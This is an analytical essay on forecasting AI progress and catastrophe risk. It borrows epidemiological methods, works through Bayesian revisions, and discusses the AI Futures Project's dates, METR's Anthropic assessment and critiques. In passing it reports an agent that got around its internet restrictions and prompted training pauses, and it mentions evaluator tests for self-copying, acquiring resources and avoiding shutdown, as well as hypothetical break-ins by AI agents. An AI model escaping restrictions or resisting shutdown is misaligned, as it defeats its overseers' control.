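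The evaluations published in 2026 cover forecasts only a few weeks ahead, so they test how well epidemiologists combine models but cannot show whether influenza scenarios stay accurate for a whole season. A major question is whether organizers should give more weight to teams that have done well before. According to Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, the CDC combined about 30 teams' forecasts in the influenza seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25 without training the ensemble on their past performance. Giving better teams more weight could matter, because only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons*.

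But a model's past success may be a poor guide, because the most useful model can change within a single winter. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026) measures how much each model improved the ensemble from week to week. A model that roughly continued the existing growth in influenza did worst around the peak, when growth was about to stop, while models that predicted little change did well. An organizer who had weighted the models by their results during the rise might have favored the wrong ones at the peak.

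Adding models does not guarantee a good forecast either. Australia's official COVID-19 ensemble contained about three models on average, fewer than the minimum of four that one American study recommends. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) reports that the ensemble performed worst during the first Omicron wave, when all four Australian teams contributed. The fourth model probably did not cause the poor performance, since Omicron was hard for everyone to forecast.

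## Revising a forecast when evidence or conditions change

The Scenario Modeling Hub had to replace its scenarios when the Omicron variant appeared, even though its models were as good as they had been a month earlier. A forecaster of AI catastrophe may also have to replace a figure that was reasonable when she published it. Readers can judge the old figure and the new one only if they know why she changed it.

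### Four causes of a changed figure

Suppose the dam engineer told the council in spring that the dam had a 10% chance of failing, and gives a different figure in the fall. She could have any of four reasons:

| Cause | What happened | Was the spring figure wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Divers found that the crack was deeper than it looked | No, it fitted what she knew |
| Corrected model | She found a mistake in her spreadsheet | Yes, from the start |
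| Changed conditions | The council lowered the water | No, it still holds for a full reservoir |
| Changed definition | She now counts a leak that floods one street as a failure | No, it still holds for a collapse |

Only the mistake in the spreadsheet counts against her earlier work, but a newspaper could report all four as "Engineer changes her mind."

### Splitting a revision into parts

A single revision can have several causes. The law of total probability lets a forecaster separate changes in how likely the scenarios are from changes in how dangerous each one is. If P₁ stands for her old probabilities and P₂ for her new ones, then

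change in P(C) = Σ [P₂(Sᵢ) − P₁(Sᵢ)] × P₁(C | Sᵢ) + Σ P₂(Sᵢ) × [P₂(C | Sᵢ) − P₁(C | Sᵢ)]

The first sum covers the scenarios' probabilities, and the second covers the danger within them.

The invented forecaster started with a 7.5% overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose several companies adopt strong safeguards, and she moves 15 percentage points of probability from fast progress without safeguards to fast progress with them. Tests then show that AI without safeguards is more dangerous than she thought, so she raises the chance of catastrophe under fast progress without safeguards from 20% to 30%.

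| | Fast, without safeguards | Fast, with safeguards | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% × 20% = 6% | 20% × 5% = 1% | 50% × 1% = 0.5% | 7.5% |
| After companies adopt safeguards | 15% × 20% = 3% | 35% × 5% = 1.75% | 0.5% | 5.25% |
| After the tests | 15% × 30% = 4.5% | 1.75% | 0.5% | 6.75% |

The safeguards lower her total by 2.25 percentage points and the tests raise it by 1.5. Someone who saw only the total fall from 7.5% to 6.75% would think very little had happened.

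The size of each part depends on which she counts first. If she had started with the tests, they would have added 3 points and the safeguards would have taken away 3.75. The total change is the same, so she can use either order as long as she says which. She also needs to publish the numbers behind both totals, which Carlsmith did not do when he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. If she has changed her definition of catastrophe too, she should first recalculate the old total under the new definition.

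### How much new evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. Its simplest form uses odds, where 1:1 means a 50% chance and 3:1 means 75%:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The invented forecaster gives fast progress a 50% chance, or odds of 1:1. She thinks an AI has a 60% chance of finishing a software project that would take people several weeks by the end of the year if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. If the AI succeeds, she multiplies her odds by 60 ÷ 20 = 3, which gives 3:1, or a 75% chance of fast progress. The AI has a 40% chance of failing if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow, so if it fails, she multiplies her odds by 40 ÷ 80 = ½, which gives 1:2, or a 33% chance of fast progress.

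Suppose the result tells her nothing about safeguards, or about the danger within each scenario. Her total then changes as follows:

| Scenario | Now | If the AI succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, without safeguards | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| Fast, with safeguards | 20% | 30% | 13.3% |
| Slow | 50% | 25% | 66.7% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 7.5% | 10.75% | 5.33% |

### Why a forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction

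The forecaster thinks the AI has a 40% chance of succeeding, the average of 60% and 20%. Her estimate will be 10.75% if it succeeds and 5.33% if it fails, so her expected estimate at the end of the year is 0.4 × 10.75% + 0.6 × 5.33% = 7.5%, the same as now. This holds for any rational forecaster and any evidence, because a forecaster who expected her estimate to be 9% next year would already have a reason to say 9%.

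She may still know which way her estimate is more likely to move. Here she has a 60% chance of lowering it, but the possible rise is larger than the possible fall. Revisions to dates can be much more lopsided. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that starts without it, so that on average it arrives in year ten. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without it, which moves the average date one year later, and a 10% chance that it arrives that year, nine years earlier than the average, so the expected revision is zero. A forecaster in this position could postpone her date every year for a decade without making a mistake.

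The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin based a test on this principle in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

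| Successive estimates | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 80%, 50%, 80% | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A forecaster whose estimates on many questions look like the first row is probably too timid, because she keeps making small revisions in the same direction when she could have made a larger one at once. One whose estimates look like the second row is probably overreacting. The equality holds only on average, so a single series of revisions proves little, since a rational forecaster can receive three pieces of good evidence in a row. Even over many questions, a failed test could result from bad starting estimates rather than bad updating.

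The test also needs a series of probabilities, given over time, for one fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2030." AI forecasters have mostly published median dates, and the test cannot be applied to those.

### The AI Futures Project's dates since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept an unusually long record of their revisions. This table combines the history the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 with the dates in its three later updates. The milestone being forecast changes several times.

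| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI, inferred from a forecast of human-level AI | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | The same | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | AGI for Kokotajlo, transformative AI for Lifland | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
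| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, at full technical speed | November 2027 | January 2030 |
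| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, at full technical speed | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier until 2022, later from 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier again. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that he was too slow to update. He had started from a late date partly because he thought people who work on AI were biased toward early ones.

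Lifland's stated reasons cover two of the four causes. His reason in 2022 was new evidence that AI had progressed faster than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved his date to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November 2025 he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two revisions in 2024 that together brought his date forward by 15 years, though a sentence written at the time would have preserved the reason.

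The reason a forecaster records for a revision may be incomplete. Kokotajlo credited Lifland and Jurkovic's work on gaps for moving his forecast to 2028, but he added that it had probably convinced him only because events, such as slower gains from training larger models, had already shaped his intuitions.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed their reasons for moving their forecast for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

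Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons doubled steadily every four months, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months. The change was a judgment about how to interpret time horizons and was not required by any new measurement.

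By August, Lifland and colleagues had a method that did not need such a threshold. They extended the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation gave May 2028, but Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier.

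The hardest input to measure is present uplift. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2x gives a forecast of May 2029, and starting from 4x gives September 2027.

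### The update of November 10, 2026

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's employees and examining its internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

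The estimate relies on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

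METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 in the index is about 0.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

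Everyone on the team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The post's title states that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All," without giving the probability or the slowdown condition.

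They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste," its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
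| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' rule by simulation. The team ran its model with many combinations of parameters, discarded the runs that did not match the evidence, and looked at what happened next in the others. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs implied slower growth and so gave later dates.

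Filtering this way treats 1.7 as certain, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.6, even if the 80% figure is right. A prior probability of 4% means odds of 1:24, so to raise them to 1:1, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if AI had sped up progress that much as if it had not. A reader who already thought the model was badly wrong would need less evidence, and the team suspects that it was wrong. The team's final forecasts also draw on more than this calculation.

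Several of the other methods use data from Anthropic or reports by its staff, so together they provide less independent support than the same number of unrelated methods would. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person doesn't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

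### What readers could not check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a road map. Outsiders who want to revise a forecast using Bayes' rule therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong the evidence is.

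METR listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress further. Infobae reports that METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

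The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought many people were updating late because they had not taken earlier evidence seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had already published an estimate of its overall acceleration six weeks earlier, of at least 1.5, and later published one of about 1.7. If he is right, the large revision in November partly makes up for revisions the team should have made in September and October.

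In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the direction. He argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and that data on real work at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark index measures the speed of research. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable details, so he could not directly test METR's claim about that company.

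The evidence supports an earlier date than the one forecast in August. It gives weaker support for the claim that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, because it relies so heavily on one company's data, most of which is secret.

### Grading AI 2027

The team has also used AI 2027 itself to update its dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates a pace multiplier for each quantitative prediction. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. If a change was predicted to take six months and took twelve, the pace is 0.5.

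In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. A preliminary analysis in July, with more data, gave about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. To turn a pace into a date, a forecaster divides the time between publication and an event in the story by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) ÷ pace

AI 2027 moves from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The other dates in this table follow from the formula:

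| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The formula assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly, and adjusting their 65% figure for this gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. AI that speeds up research would make the dates earlier.

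The pace of progress relative to AI 2027's predictions varied widely between measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, later than in the scenario, where leading companies are worth that much by June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

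The choice of average changes the result too. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They thought the two higher figures were worse guides, but the difference between 65% and 84% moves the forecast date of superintelligence by almost a year.

Even for one metric, the pace relative to the forecast depends on which prediction is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model in which events keep to the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve that Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared.

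The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The team itself estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of the predicted level. A team member replied that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since risen above the scenario's prediction. The 17% figure was low mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected their starting point. They now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed.

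By November, the team thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. This comparison used a related quantity, the overall pace of AI progress, and new evidence from one company. Still, a research speed-up went from the worst grade to ahead of schedule within nine months, so an average pace is a poor guide to the measure that matters most to the story.

### The politics of AI 2027 after the training pauses

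The grades cover technology and business much better than politics. Alexander summarizes the story's political assumptions in *Introducing AI 2027*. The US government starts taking AI seriously in early 2027 and draws AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defense contractors. China steals the leading model and stays close behind, and an arms race follows.

Real companies slowed down earlier than the ones in the story, where the decision about whether to keep using a dangerous model doesn't come until the fall of 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

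| Assumption in AI 2027 | Situation by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading companies keep training until the crisis of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 |
| Competition keeps them from slowing for long | Rivals backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Anthropic's models improved faster |
| The government draws companies in from early 2027 | The Trump administration encouraged them to police themselves |
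| China steals the leading model in February 2027 | The date has not arrived |

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The assumption that nobody slows down has failed, but the assumption that competition limits any slowdown still looks reasonable. COVID-19 scenarios stayed valid for 22 weeks on average. AI 2027 has had an easier test so far, because most of its political events happen in 2027.

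The pauses also make the forecast's condition more important. In August the team assumed progress as fast as technically feasible, which even a two-week pause for safety would violate. In November it assumed only that there would be no "substantial deliberate slowdown," which a short pause might not violate. Some of the difference between the two forecasts could therefore come from how the condition was worded.

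### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters who name in advance the evidence that would change their forecast will find it harder to explain that evidence away later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review published in April 2026, recommends that governments set such triggers. For example, it says that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

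Sarma and colleagues at RAND also think governments should base different decisions on different evidence. For example, governments could adjust job training once AI visibly displaces workers, but should tie security measures to what AI can do. They think annual reviews would be too slow if powerful systems may arrive in the late 2020s.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. The company had set an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. A trigger such as "substantially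 automates more than half of AI research" leaves even more room for argument, because people could measure "half" by tasks, working hours or discoveries.

A useful trigger therefore needs a measurement, an independent person to make it, and a deadline. With a deadline, an event's failure to occur also counts as evidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies this idea to someone else's forecast by working out what would have to happen along the way for Anthropic's prediction to remain likely. The invented forecaster could also publish in advance how she would revise her forecast: 10.75% if the AI finishes its project by December 31, and 5.33% if it does not.

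Forecasters should also say afterwards which belief turned out wrong. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster explains that he had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's if the results were easy and inexpensive to check, but the real factor seemed to be about 20. This explanation lets readers consider whether his mistake affects his other forecasts, which they could not do if he had published only a new date.

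In an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts had put the risk at 20% and skeptics at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

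A forecaster can't expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction, but she can expect someone else's to. Skeptics who think the evaluator will find nothing can expect the worried experts to become less worried, while the worried experts expect the skeptics to become more worried.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers might change people's estimates. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The average new question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Superforecasters tend to be more skeptical than worried experts, who might have ranked the questions differently.

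The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So part of their disagreement is about how soon AI could do such harm, and a few uneventful years before 2030 would not show that the danger had passed.

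## Which epidemiological methods work for AI

The Scenario Modeling Hub discovered that its ranges were too narrow by comparing them with hospitals' weekly patient counts. No comparable counts exist for AI catastrophes, but some of the Hub's methods need only careful wording and organization, so AI forecasters could copy those now.

| Method | What it needs | Does AI supply it? | Nearest substitute |
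|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scenarios answered by several teams | Precise wording and several willing groups | Mostly, though few groups have models | A panel of individual experts |
| A causal model with measured parameters | A known mechanism and data on each step | Partly for AI progress, no for catastrophe | A model of progress joined to stated judgments about danger |
| Regular surveillance data | The same quantity, measured the same way for years | Partly | Several imperfect indicators |
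| Frequent scoring | Outcomes that arrive within months | Yes for progress and small harms, no for catastrophe | Scores on near-term questions |
| An ensemble of independent models | Teams that make different mistakes | Rarely | Answers collected before the forecasters talk |
| Comparison of measures within one model | A causal model in which one thing can change while the rest stays fixed | Not yet | Carefully worded conditional questions |

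### Scenarios, models and comparisons

Shared scenarios are the easiest method to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute already gives everyone on its panel the same descriptions of slow and rapid progress, but it asks individuals for their judgment, while the Hub asked teams to run models. Sarma and colleagues describe several models that could be included in an AI hub, including Tom Davidson's model of how fast capabilities grow and one from the research group Epoch AI that adds economic effects. If these modelers and the AI Futures Project all ran the same scenario, readers could see how much of the difference between their forecast dates comes from their assumptions and how much from their models.

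AI forecasting models are weaker than epidemiologists' models. The inputs to CDC's Ebola spreadsheet included how many people each patient infected per day and for how many days, and field workers could collect data on both. One well-known model of AI timelines starts from the amount of computation the human brain performs, and researchers' estimates of that amount differ by orders of magnitude. Modest changes to such inputs can move the model's forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues add that neither this model nor Davidson's has been systematically replicated by independent researchers.

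Epidemiologists compare measures by changing one number in a model, such as the vaccination rate, and keeping the rest fixed. AI forecasters usually have to ask people conditional questions instead, and the answers can be misleading about cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from politics. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could then correctly expect a bad economy after a Democratic victory, even if Democrats do nothing to harm it.

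The same thing could happen with safeguards. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that the government is more likely to act if it is hard. All the numbers are invented:

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government imposes strong safeguards | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of catastrophe without them | 2% | 20% |
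| Chance of catastrophe with them | 1% | 10% |

Safeguards halve the chance of catastrophe in both columns. But if asked for the overall chance, she should answer 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2% given strong safeguards and 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% without them. A minister who saw only these two answers would conclude that safeguards make catastrophe more likely. The organizers could avoid this by asking about each column separately, or by specifying that the government adopted the safeguards for an unrelated reason.

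The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasting programs can distinguish the two kinds of question, according to Astral Codex Ten. The test uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved point with one thing changed to see the change's real effect.

### Data on AI

Unlike hospital admissions, which mean roughly the same thing from one winter to the next, AI benchmarks become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators at once.

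Some useful indicators come from outside AI research. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI publishes its figure regularly, but the figure includes crimes that didn't involve AI and leaves out unreported ones.

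Political events are harder to count. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The question's wording made this clear, but it excluded an event that many readers would have thought relevant.

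### A sketch of one AI round

A first round could cover 2027, with one scenario for each combination of fast or slow AI progress and strong or weak safeguards. The designers might define fast progress as METR's time horizon doubling every four months, and slow progress as doubling every nine. Strong safeguards could mean that the three largest American developers let outside evaluators test each new model before employees use it, and halt any training run in which an AI agent leaves its authorized network. Weak safeguards could mean that developers test their own models and decide for themselves when to halt training.

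To keep the comparison fair, the scenarios with strong safeguards would state that the companies had agreed to them before anyone knew how the models of 2027 would behave. Each team would then project outcomes that become known by early 2028. One invented team might submit these medians, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Scenario | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2027 | Confirmed break-ins by AI agents at outside organizations | Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release |
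|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, weak safeguards | $42 billion (32–60) | 14 (5–35) | 35% |
| Fast progress, strong safeguards | $38 billion (30–52) | 5 (1–14) | 30% |
| Slow progress, weak safeguards | $31 billion (26–40) | 6 (2–15) | 15% |
| Slow progress, strong safeguards | $30 billion (25–38) | 2 (0–6) | 12% |

If time horizons double every four and a half months and developers keep testing their own models, the organizers would score only the first row. If reported losses then reach $66 billion, this team's range of $32–60 billion would score 88, which is 28 for its width plus 10 × 6 for missing by $6 billion. A team that had given a range of $30–70 billion would get a better (lower) score of 40.

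Outside evaluators would probably notice break-ins that companies miss, so strong safeguards could raise the number of confirmed break-ins while lowering the real number, much as wider testing finds more cases of a disease. The organizers could reduce this problem by asking the same outside investigators to look for break-ins in every scenario.

The teams could also estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in each scenario. The organizers should print those estimates in a separate table marked as unscored. Otherwise, readers might assume that a good score for forecasting cybercrime in 2028 supports an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

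### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept most of this round. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they support using forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects to help governments, but object to basing policy on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

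A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers do this when they price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

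A forecaster who has no reference class can use a tested theory instead. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to destroy world agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and government, and no comparable theory exists for either.

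A forecaster with neither can still point to her track record, but skill at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor see extinction from AI as similarly unlike anything forecasters have practiced predicting.

For a familiar disease, epidemiologists have data from past winters, a theory of transmission that researchers have tested on many diseases, and millions of scored forecasts. They had less to rely on in March 2020, when Imperial College had to adapt an influenza simulation to model COVID-19. The difference between epidemics and AI is one of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it is very large.

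They also make the political argument that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. If it bans the open release of AI models, it has to justify the loss to companies and researchers who would have used them, and a forecast is a poor justification when the forecasters cannot explain how they reached their estimate.

A reader commenting under the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk," which is also a claim about the probability of existential catastrophe. Governments can't avoid deciding whether to restrict AI by refusing to estimate that probability, since leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision.

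Officials often need to know only whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The break-even probability is 1%, because 0.1 × 1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 3% should support the measure, and one who puts it at 0.3% should oppose it. If the measure cost only $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1% and both should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this cheaper one, which make sense across a wide range of estimates. They warn against applying such calculations to extinction, because if it is treated as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero could justify any cost.

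Defenders of forecasting also reply that people can see disagreements in numbers that words hide. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that numbers don't communicate much, since people interpret the same number so differently. But without the number, nobody would have known that her optimism included a 15% chance of doom.

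As a compromise, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could use AI forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This works for preparations because they are fairly cheap, but it doesn't settle whether to stop AI development, which would be costly if the danger turned out to be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a 5% estimate of extinction risk is a judgment and that governments shouldn't treat it as a measurement. Their argument does not show that the true probability is low, and they acknowledge that they left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it.

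### Decades without a catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in each decade and another gives 10%. If a decade passes without one, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second had given it 90%. By Bayes' rule, the decade favors the first by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. This table shows what happens to someone who starts out trusting them equally:

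| Decades without a catastrophe | Odds in favor of the 1% forecaster | Confidence that she is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 31 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

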